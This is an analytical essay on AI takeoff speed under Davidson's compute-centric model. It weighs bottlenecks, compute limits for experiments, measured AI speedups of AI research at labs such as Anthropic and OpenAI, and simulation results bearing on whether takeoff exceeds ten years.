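Economists have a reason to doubt that partial automation would bring large gains. Farming became much more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, while work that is hard to automate, such as teaching and nursing, grew. When output depends on many tasks, the least productive ones limit it, and improving the others eventually stops helping. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones formalised this in the 2017 work on AI and economic growth that Davidson's model draws on.

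When a reader asked about this, Davidson replied that his model already includes it, because once AI automates a task, that task matters less and the scarce ones become the bottleneck. The disagreement is therefore about ρ and which tasks remain. If AI does half of the research, it can multiply output by at most 8 when ρ is −0.5 and by at most 2.8 when ρ is −2. However negative ρ is, output still doubles, because the researchers whose tasks AI has taken over can work on other tasks.

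That minimum assumes workers can change tasks quickly. A programmer may not be good at choosing research directions, and Davidson acknowledged that his model ignores the time people need to retrain. He thought this would matter less if AI took over parts of many jobs rather than the whole of some jobs. If half the staff had nothing useful to do once AI took over their tasks, the gain could disappear.

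Weak links can also exist within the algorithms. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by a factor of a thousand only about halves the total, a gain of 0.3 OOMs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that this will produce "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever it is good at and progress then stalls until AI can help with the rest. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

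The objection can't hold throughout takeoff, which by definition ends when AI can do every cognitive task, including the weakest links. The speedup during takeoff depends on how early AI can do those tasks. If AI does half of the research until shortly before the end, output at ρ = −0.5 is two to eight times higher for most of takeoff. The enormous multiples in the bottom row of the table would come too late to make much difference.

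### Could experiments run short of chips?

AI labour cannot replace the chips that experiments run on. If researchers have to test their ideas by training models, a million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people used might spend most of their time waiting. But more thinking can reduce the number of chips they need, because researchers can choose their experiments more carefully or learn from small ones before running a large one.

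Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing in AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and how strongly the companies shifted towards it shows how easily one can replace the other. Economists call this the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing, but if it is below 1, scarce computing eventually holds research back however much labour there is.

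Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which suggested that labour and computing could easily replace each other. But a realistic experiment may need more computing as models grow, so they then replaced total computing in their analysis with the number of nearly full-size experiments a company could run. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to salaries, yet companies were spending a larger share of their money on them. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

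If the elasticity is above 1, AI that can fully replace human researchers could set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips, as long as discoveries don't get harder too quickly. If it is below 1, runaway progress would require discoveries to get easier so fast that people could have achieved it without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

They don't claim to know which version is right. The data for the first are better, but if total computing were the right measure, allowing for the size of models shouldn't have changed the result so much. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training every year, a ratio taken from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments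 used nine times as much computing as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect their results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

AI might also relieve the shortage by helping researchers learn as much from smaller experiments. If experiments could be a tenth the size, the same chips could run ten times as many. But Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements appear only in large runs, which suggests that small experiments could miss them. The calculation assumes that neither people nor AI will get better at learning from small experiments.

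Even if chips limit research, AI can still help up to a point. Suppose computing makes up two-thirds of research costs, in line with an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models goes on researchers' salaries. Unlimited AI labour could then multiply research output by at most 2.25 if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is two-thirds (ρ = −0.5), or by at most 1.5 if it is one-half. These limits rise as developers add chips, and there is no limit if the elasticity is 1 or more.

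### How weak the feedback would have to be

At the recent pace of growth, the ten-year claim holds without any speedup from AI. AI's contribution to research matters if human investment slows. In the 12-year and 13-year cases, the first ten years cover 3.3 and 3.1 of the four orders of magnitude, so AI would have to contribute the remaining 0.7 or 0.9 for the claim to hold.

If AI permanently multiplies yearly research output by m, cumulative research also ends up m times larger than it would have been. Algorithms then gain an extra

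r × log10(m) OOMs.

| Research output multiplied by | Extra OOMs if r = 0.8 | Extra OOMs if r = 1.25 | Extra OOMs if r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

With returns of 1.25, AI has to multiply research on algorithms by about 3.5 in the 12-year case and 5.5 in the 13-year case. At ρ = −0.5 and with unlimited AI labour, it could do so by automating only 33% to 43% of research tasks. At the minimum output for each share, it would need to automate 71% to 82%. It would also have to reach that level several years before the end of the decade, because research takes time to accumulate.

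This is much less than runaway progress requires. Four orders of magnitude correspond to about 60 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With returns of 1, research productivity would have to rise by roughly 3% to 4% per point. The estimated rise is 9%, and self-sustaining acceleration requires 15%. Even if the 9% estimate were more than double the true value, the ten-year claim would still hold in these two cases, apart from the delay.

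A shortage of chips for experiments weakens the claim that a takeoff of more than ten years requires AGI to be very hard to develop more than weak links among human tasks do. If the shortage limits AI's contribution to a factor of 1.5 to 2.25, algorithms gain only 0.2 to 0.4 orders of magnitude at returns of 1.25, and better algorithms alone don't shorten either takeoff to ten years.

Better chips might make up the difference, because Davidson put the returns to chip research at about 5. Cumulative spending on chip research had been growing by about 5% a year, so the total was worth around 20 years of research at the current rate. Doubling chip research for a full decade would make the total about 39% larger than otherwise and add roughly 0.7 OOMs. The gain within the decade would be smaller, since factories need time to produce new designs and AI wouldn't double chip research as soon as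 takeoff began. The returns may also be falling as chips approach physical limits. But even half of the 0.7 OOMs, added to the 0.2 to 0.4 OOMs from algorithms, would be about enough in the 12-year case.

If the gap is wider, at six OOMs, crossing it would take about 19 years at the slow pace of the 13-year case, so AI would have to supply 2.9 OOMs for takeoff to finish within ten years. If those gains came only from algorithms, with returns of 1.25, research output would have to increase more than 200-fold. Moderately strong feedback therefore isn't enough to keep takeoff under ten years if human investment slows that much. This is true even though AGI is no harder to develop than Davidson expected, since a six-OOM gap starting from 1e29 FLOP puts AGI at 1e35, a tenth of his median.

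## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

If investment by people slows sharply, AI has to multiply research on algorithms by about 3.5 to 5.5 for a takeoff across four orders of magnitude (OOMs) to finish within ten years. The reported effects of AI on productivity so far range from a 12-fold gain to a loss of nearly a fifth, partly because the reports measure different things.

### From lines of code to the pace of progress

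People who say that AI is speeding up research may mean that it writes a large share of the code, shortens particular tasks, helps each researcher get more done, or makes AI as a whole improve faster. Only the last is the crossing speed, and it can be small even when the other effects are large.

Suppose a researcher spends 100 hours on a project, 25 writing code and 75 choosing ideas, running experiments and interpreting results. AI then writes 80% of the code, replacing 20 hours of work with five hours of giving instructions and checking. That part is now four times faster, but the project still takes 85 hours, so the researcher's output rises by only 18%. If algorithms improve 18% faster as a result, they contribute 0.59 OOMs a year instead of 0.5. Effective compute then grows by 1.29 OOMs a year instead of 1.2, which is about 7% faster.

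Real data show a similar gap between how much code AI writes and how much it raises programmers' output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated that AI writes 29% of American programmers' functions in the language Python. In the summary of their published data (2026), they estimated that this raises programmers' quarterly output by 3.6%.

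Anthropic's figures are much higher. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems in May 2026. Anthropic also found that lines merged per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes. Measured AI use is lower in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of proposed changes across over 2,000 open-source code repositories. This figure is a minimum because AI-written code often leaves no trace.

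### Experiments and field studies of programmers

The most rigorous study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The 16 programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the researchers decided at random which of 246 tasks allowed AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

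The trial used tools from early 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so it doesn't measure the effect of late-2026 models. Its participants also knew their code very well already and had the least to gain from help. The trial is still a good reason not to take self-reported productivity gains at face value, including those in a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

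*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output of *pull requests* within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review. The data covered 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because keen programmers tend to adopt AI first, the study compared each programmer's output before and after adoption, and adjusted for the general trend using colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed.

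Output rose by about 12% when a programmer started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company approached its target only in the tenth month. With stricter controls for the general trend, the gain was about 1.5-fold. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase, and the new pull requests were larger than before. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

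The gains were concentrated in newer code and barely present in the oldest. Reviewers also had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and they increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, so average quality may not have suffered, but the total number of reversals rose with the number of changes. The company paid for unlimited AI use and was unusually keen on it, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper limit than to the industry average.

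More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched over 100,000 GitHub programmers with records of their AI use. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But software releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). App stores had somewhat more new apps, but app use didn't increase.

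Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work between writing code and releasing a product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which corresponds to ρ = −3 in Davidson's model of research, where he assumed −0.5. If AI automates half of the tasks, output can rise at most eightfold with his value, but only about 2.5-fold with theirs.

This estimate may be too pessimistic for AI research. Releasing an app involves design, marketing and approval, and the app then has to compete for users' attention. A laboratory can use a faster training method as soon as it works. The estimate also describes firms that have had the tools for a year or two and haven't reorganised around them. But AI research has slow steps too, such as deciding what to try and waiting for the results of large experiments.

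### What the laboratories report

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate the share. Even so, growth this fast would be hard to explain by measurement error alone.

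OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A system that needs help that often can still save time, but much less than the name "intern" suggests.

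How OpenAI uses its computing power is more informative, because chips that run coding agents can't run experiments at the same time. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The company presumably thinks the agents are worth more than some of the experiments it could have run. The starting share was probably tiny, though, and OpenAI didn't say how large the share had become.

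Anthropic's staff surveys are weaker evidence. Engineers using Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold gain in productivity in spring 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that by October, users of the company's best internal model reported a gain of around 12-fold, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR took the October figure from informal Slack polls and considered it very weak evidence. METR (2026) had earlier criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and coarse questions, and because people answer such questions badly.

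None of this shows whether AI can do the parts of research that are hard to specify. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested this by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. With six days and thousands of dollars of computing, the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

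Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. But the result fits OpenAI's figures and the surveys of programmers, in which AI does a lot of the implementation and people still direct it. In Davidson's terms, AI has automated some research tasks but barely affected others, which limits the gain.

How long this lasts depends on how much of AI research is about judgement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has recently excelled at, where persistence and many easy gains can make up for a lack of deep insight. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith contrasts this argument with work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress is costing more and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. Both could be right, since AI might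 find many small improvements quickly and then run out of them.

### Is AI improving faster?

The best public measure of overall progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which about 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. AI assistance is unlikely to have caused the speedup, because it began almost a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code.

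Progress has accelerated little further in the public record, even though coding agents improved a great deal between August 2025 and September 2026. Over that period, the best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year.

The technology writer Ramez Naam used this kind of evidence in September 2026 to argue that no runaway acceleration was in sight. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published the same month, also concluded that the feedback was too weak, but by a much smaller margin. It put the productivity gain at 9% per point on the index, compared with the required 15%.

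Much of this difference could come from the survey behind the 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released when AI had no clear effect on engineers' speed. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point, but the paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Using the 1.4-fold to twofold gains in METR's survey of technical workers instead gives only 2% to 4% per point. The feedback would then have to be roughly three to seven times stronger to sustain itself, which is much closer to Naam's estimate.

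For the ten-year claim, though, 3% to 4% per point is about enough, even if human investment slows. The higher survey figures would comfortably support the claim, but the lower ones would leave it in doubt.

Newer evidence suggests the feedback is stronger than the public record shows. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic with access to data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

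The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone.

This is the most direct measurement yet of the feedback in Davidson's argument, but several things weaken it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where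 AI improves fastest, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders also can't check the analysis properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

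The company's own estimates had been rising too. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the increase to METR's 1.9 came from including unreleased models. The public index may look steady because it covers only released models. Someone who sees only those can reasonably conclude that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

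Forecasters hadn't expected a speed-up this large so soon. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. A doubling at one company, as measured by an index, is smaller than a tripling, but it happened within about a year.

Anthropic has committed to a formal threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has, and that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.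 Her extrapolation assumes that each speed-up leads to another at least as large, and one year of data from one company can't establish that.

### How much automation the measurements imply

Davidson's model makes it possible to compare these measurements with the share of research that AI has automated. Suppose AI speeds up only research on algorithms, which contributed about 0.5 of the recent 1.2 OOMs a year, and that the growth of training compute doesn't change. Then

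pace of progress = (0.7 + 0.5 × research output) ÷ 1.2,

where research output and the pace both equal 1 without AI. For each share of research tasks, the table gives the range from the minimum to the maximum that the model allows:

| Share of research tasks automated | Pace if ρ = −0.5 (Davidson) | Pace if ρ = −3 (Demirer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 to 1.15 times | 1.05 to 1.06 times |
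| 20% | 1.1 to 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 40% | 1.3 to 2.5 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| 60% | 1.6 to 7 times | 1.6 to 2 times |

If AI could automate 5% of cognitive work and 10% of AI research, progress should be only 5% to 15% faster than without it. A change that small would be difficult to see in the public index, where a rise of either 14 or 16 points a year could be normal variation. Davidson's model therefore predicts the steady growth seen in the index if AI can still automate only well under a fifth of cognitive work.

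If AI had already passed that level, that would count against the model. Davidson suggested that AI might do 40% of AI research by the time it could do a fifth of all cognitive work, and progress should then be at least 1.3 times as fast. If the pace really had not changed, either AI research would be harder to automate than he thought or the people whose tasks AI had taken over would not be doing useful work elsewhere. Takeoff could then last more than ten years if investment slowed, even if AGI were no harder to develop than he expected.

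If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. For that, AI must have automated between 28% and 63% of research tasks if ρ = −0.5, or between 53% and 63% if ρ = −3. With the lower estimate of 1.4 and the same share due to AI, the range is 17% to 43% under Davidson's assumption. Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its research would correspond to progress 1.15 to 1.6 times as fast, which overlaps with the company's September estimate of at least 1.5.

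Most of these figures are in the range where Davidson expected takeoff to begin. They don't show that it has begun, because AI may be doing a much larger share of AI research than of other work. Code is easy to check, and AI companies employ people who know how to use the models and have more reason than anyone to automate their own work. AI could do half of the research at Anthropic and still do only 5% of the cognitive work in the economy.

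That would be a problem for Davidson's definition of takeoff, but it would support his conclusion. The feedback would already be strong when takeoff started, so AI would speed up the whole interval, not just the later part. For AI to progress 1.7 times as fast while compute grows at its usual rate, research on algorithms must be about 2.7 times as productive as it would be without AI. If takeoff would take 12 years without AI's help, a lasting gain of 3.5 times is enough to shorten it to ten. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic therefore already has most of that gain, even though AI can't yet clearly do a fifth of cognitive work. On the lower estimate, the gain is about 1.8 times, roughly half of what the 12-year case requires.

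## Which assumptions give a takeoff of more than ten years in simulations

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates a takeoff in which AI helps increasingly with research while spending, chips and the size of the economy also change. In its published scenarios, takeoff lasts from about five months to 27 years, and up to 64 years if AI does nothing to speed things up.

### One step of the model

Each step starts with the effective compute used in the largest training run. A fixed curve converts this into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Under Davidson's best guesses, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP and all of them at 1e36. The model also calculates whether the world has enough chips to automate those tasks.

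The next part of the step is production, for which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives separate formulas for goods and services, chip research, and algorithm research. Each formula combines people, equipment and AI, and the scarce inputs limit how much the plentiful ones can add. Equipment does tasks that neither people nor AI can do. In algorithm research, the equipment is the computing power for experiments. Davidson guessed that unlimited AGI with no new equipment would multiply world output by about six and progress in chip research by about 100.

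This production determines the starting conditions for the next step. Research improves chips and algorithms, and a bigger economy has more to spend on chips, which add to the stock from earlier years. Human investment and automation multiply each other's effects. If investment doubles the inputs to chip research and automation doubles what those inputs achieve, chip research quadruples. If automation raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster.

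The model includes some constraints that slow progress. Chip research can't use more than 1% of world output, and the returns to research shrink as technology approaches its physical limits. *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which chips six orders of magnitude from the limit have returns of 2, which fall to 1 after three more orders of magnitude of progress.

A shortage of chips to run AGI copies rarely slows takeoff. With Davidson's best guesses, the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time anyone trained one. Developers could use some of that capacity to let a less capable system think for longer. For example, he suggested that a training run a tenth of the required size might be enough if the AI then got 100 times the thinking time. He thought this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude or more, so even with a training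 requirement of 1e38 FLOP, developers may not need to carry out a run that large.

### Ten thousand simulations

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Davidson gave most inputs a best guess, a conservative value that slows takeoff and an aggressive value that speeds it up, and each draw was equally likely to fall on either side of the best guess. He drew the training requirement separately, from a distribution based on Cotra's. Epoch AI then repeated the exercise with a lower distribution:

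| Percentile | Takeoff if the median requirement is about 1e36 FLOP | Takeoff if it is about 1e31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| 99th | 28 years | 20 years |

Interpolating between these figures gives a takeoff of more than ten years in roughly 15% of the simulations with the higher requirements and roughly 5% of those with the lower ones.

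Both columns leave out simulations in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100. With the higher requirements, these make up 10% to 20% of simulations. If takeoff would have lasted more than ten years in every one of them, the 15% would rise to between 24% and 32%. These simulations would be only weak evidence against the claim that a long takeoff requires AGI to be very hard to develop, because AGI is presumably very hard to develop in most of them.

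Measuring takeoff from 20% to 100% automation of AI research tasks makes it look longer. With the higher requirements, the median is then 4.3 years and the 80th percentile is 9.6 years. This period starts earlier because AI usually automates 20% of AI research before it automates 20% of the economy.

In the simulations, most of the acceleration happens in the last five years before full automation. Ten years before, the median doubling time is 2.9 years for the efficiency of algorithms and 3.1 years for FLOP per dollar. Five years before, the figures are 2.4 and 2.7 years, and one year before, they are 0.2 and 0.3. So if a takeoff lasts more than ten years, progress in its early part is probably close to the pace people can achieve by themselves, and a slowdown in human investment at that stage would lengthen the takeoff the most.

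### Five scenarios with and without AI's help

*Takeoff speeds report* compares five scenarios, each simulated once normally and once without the speed-up from automation:

| Scenario | Takeoff with AI's help | Takeoff without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 years | 16.5 years | 4.5 |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years | 2.8 |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 years | 63.6 years | 4.1 |
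| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 2.3 |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years | 1.7 |

In the scenario names, "short", "medium" and "long" appear to describe how soon AGI arrives, which in this framework depends mostly on its training requirement. The rest of each name describes the other inputs. The medium best-guess scenario matches the five-year result Davidson gave for a requirement of 1e36 FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude. The long scenario, in which AGI is presumably much harder to develop, is the only best-guess scenario with a takeoff of more than ten years, as one would expect from his claim.

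Davidson summarised the effect of automation as a 2.5-fold speed-up. The five ratios in the table and five more for AI research tasks average close to that, but they range from 1.5 to 4.5. The speed-up is smallest in the conservative scenario, where takeoff is longest.

Without AI's help, takeoff lasts more than ten years in four of the five scenarios, including the short one. So in this model, a takeoff of under ten years depends on automation even when AGI is fairly easy to develop. However, the medium scenario without AI's help averages less than 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, about a quarter of the recent pace.

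Without AI's help, takeoff is longer in the short scenario than in the medium one, probably because there aren't enough chips to run the AI. When AGI takes little compute to train, developers can train it before the world has enough chips to replace everyone doing cognitive work, and takeoff by Davidson's definition isn't over until there are enough. AI research employs far fewer people, and for research tasks alone, takeoff in the same scenario lasts 8.8 years instead of 16.5. Takeoff can be long in this way even though AGI is easy to train, but only if AI contributes nothing to the supply of chips or the efficiency of algorithms.

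For the medium scenario without AI's help, Davidson's summary gives about 12 years, whereas the appendix to his full report gives 14.0. The appendix also gives 12.5 years for research tasks, so the summary's figure may refer to those.

If takeoff would last 14 years without AI's help, rather than 12, AI has to contribute much more to shorten it to ten. The first ten years would cover 2.9 of the four OOMs, so AI would have to supply the remaining 1.1 instead of 0.7. If returns to research are 1.25 and AI's whole contribution comes from better algorithms, AI would have to multiply research on algorithms by about eight instead of 3.5. METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies a gain of about 2.7, only a third of the gain needed.

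### The 1e38 threshold

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson could hardly get a takeoff of more than ten years below 1e38 FLOP, and simple arithmetic shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose 20%-AI takes 1e28 FLOP, which was roughly his minimum. The requirement for AGI that makes takeoff last exactly ten years is then:

| Average growth in OOMs per year | Where the rate comes from | Requirement for AGI |
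|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | medium scenario without AI's help | 1e31 |
| 0.4 | Davidson's later rate for human investment alone | 1e32 |
| 0.8 | medium scenario with AI's help | 1e36 |
| 1.0 | the rate that gives his threshold | 1e38 |
| 1.2 | recent record | 1e40 |

Every change of 0.1 OOMs a year in the average speed changes the threshold by a factor of ten. The starting point matters just as much. In his best-guess scenario, 20%-AI takes 1e32 FLOP rather than 1e28, which multiplies every figure in the last column by 10,000. The threshold of 1e38 therefore assumes a particular speed and starting point, and slower growth would lower it.

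A compute requirement above the threshold doesn't guarantee a takeoff of more than ten years. With his other best guesses, takeoff in the model lasts about 8.6 years even if AGI needs 1e39 FLOP and the gap is seven orders of magnitude. This fits his remark that long takeoffs are hard to produce.

The medium scenario with conservative inputs has a takeoff of 27 years. If it keeps the requirement at about 1e36 FLOP, as its name suggests, it is a clear counterexample to the threshold.

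A wide gap can't be the only cause. The widest gap that a requirement of 1e36 FLOP allows is eight OOMs, and crossing it in 27 years means growth of only 0.3 OOMs a year. That is less than Davidson expected from human investment alone, even though AI is helping here. So the scenario must also involve slow growth in investment, poor returns to research, severe bottlenecks or some mixture of these.

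The counterexample deserves more weight if all these inputs are likely to be unfavourable together. A takeoff of 27 years is close to the 99th percentile in the 10,000 simulations, but investment, returns and bottlenecks could all be unfavourable for the same reason. For example, if AI turned out to be much less useful in research than people had hoped, automation would contribute little and investors might also cut their spending. The threshold of 1e38 is better understood as describing what happens with moderately favourable inputs than as a limit that the model imposes.

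### What went into the results

Some of the link between long takeoffs and hard AGI comes from how Davidson sampled the inputs. He assumed a medium correlation between the training requirement and the gap, because a need for long-horizon training would raise both. He assumed another between the requirement and investment growth, because spending can grow faster from a lower base. Simulations with a high requirement therefore tend to start with a wider gap and slower investment growth. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the simulations can't provide evidence for them. Davidson also thought he had made the correlations too strong, which would make very short and very long takeoffs more common.

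He then rejected any set of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research. For example, suppose AGI needs 1e30 FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude, so AI can do 20% of tasks at 1e26 FLOP. On the model's curve, it can then do about 1% at 1e24. Developers had passed 1e24 by mid-2022, so this combination conflicts with his view that AI at the time couldn't do even 1%. In such cases he kept the training requirement and redrew the other inputs.

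The rejected combinations include those with an easy AGI and a wide gap, which would most directly contradict Davidson's claim. If AGI requires 1e30 FLOP, only gaps of less than about 3.7 OOMs remain, so takeoff can last ten years only if effective compute grows by less than 0.37 OOMs a year. Rejecting wider gaps is justified if AI couldn't do 1% of tasks in 2022, which Davidson inferred mostly from AI's small revenue.

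### The shape of the automation curve

The curve that converts effective compute into automated tasks depends on only two numbers, the training requirement for AGI and the gap. The model's code fills in the rest with fixed proportions. For a requirement of 1e36 FLOP and a gap of four OOMs, it gives:

| Share of cognitive tasks | Effective compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1e30 FLOP |
| 5% | 4e30 FLOP |
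| 10% | 1e31 FLOP |
| 20% | 1e32 FLOP |
| 50% | 5e33 FLOP |
| 100% | 1e36 FLOP |

The largest training runs of 2026 used around 1e29 effective FLOP, so on this curve their models couldn't automate anything. If AI can do between 2% and 20% of cognitive tasks, the curve's training requirements are too high. Lowering the curve to fit, while keeping the gap at four OOMs, puts the training requirement for AGI between 1e33 and 6e34 FLOP, which is one to three OOMs lower than before. This doesn't lengthen takeoff by itself, because the gap is unchanged.

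The curve may also have the wrong shape. In the model, the distance from about 1% of tasks to 20% is half as long as the distance from 20% to 100%. Davidson's best guess in *Takeoff speeds report* was that the two distances are about equal, or that the earlier one is longer. He made the earlier distance shorter so that he could simulate wide gaps without implying that AI could already do a lot of work.

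The fixed proportions also have a strange consequence. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than they had thought, but doesn't change their mind about 20%-AI. They would raise the requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP and the gap from four OOMs to seven. In the model, this also lowers the requirement for the first 5% of tasks from about 4e30 to 3e29 FLOP, so investors notice AI's potential about two and a half years sooner, even though there is no new evidence that early AI is more capable.

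The distortion affects whether takeoff stays under ten years. Under these inputs, takeoff lasts 8.6 years with the original curve, but 11 years if one edits the code so that tasks below 20% keep their old requirements. The original curve may be reasonable, since tasks that are widely spread out above 20% may be widely spread out below it too. But the difference comes entirely from an assumption that Davidson made largely for convenience. The longer version still has a requirement of 1e39 FLOP, so it doesn't contradict his claim.

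The model also assumes no delay between developing AI and using it, and no lag while people move to new tasks. Davidson corrected for such frictions afterwards by making takeoff about 30% longer in general. He also raised the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in ability. Together, these adjustments raised his 80th percentile for takeoff length from 7.6 years to 10 and his 90th from 12.5 to 20. The frictions thus explain much of why his own probability of a takeoff longer than ten years, one in five, is higher than the simulations'.

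### The most influential inputs

To find out which inputs matter most, Davidson changed each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. These had the largest effect on the length of takeoff, in order:

1. the training requirement for AGI
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the loss from running research in parallel, where researchers duplicate each other's work
4. the returns to research on algorithms
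5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
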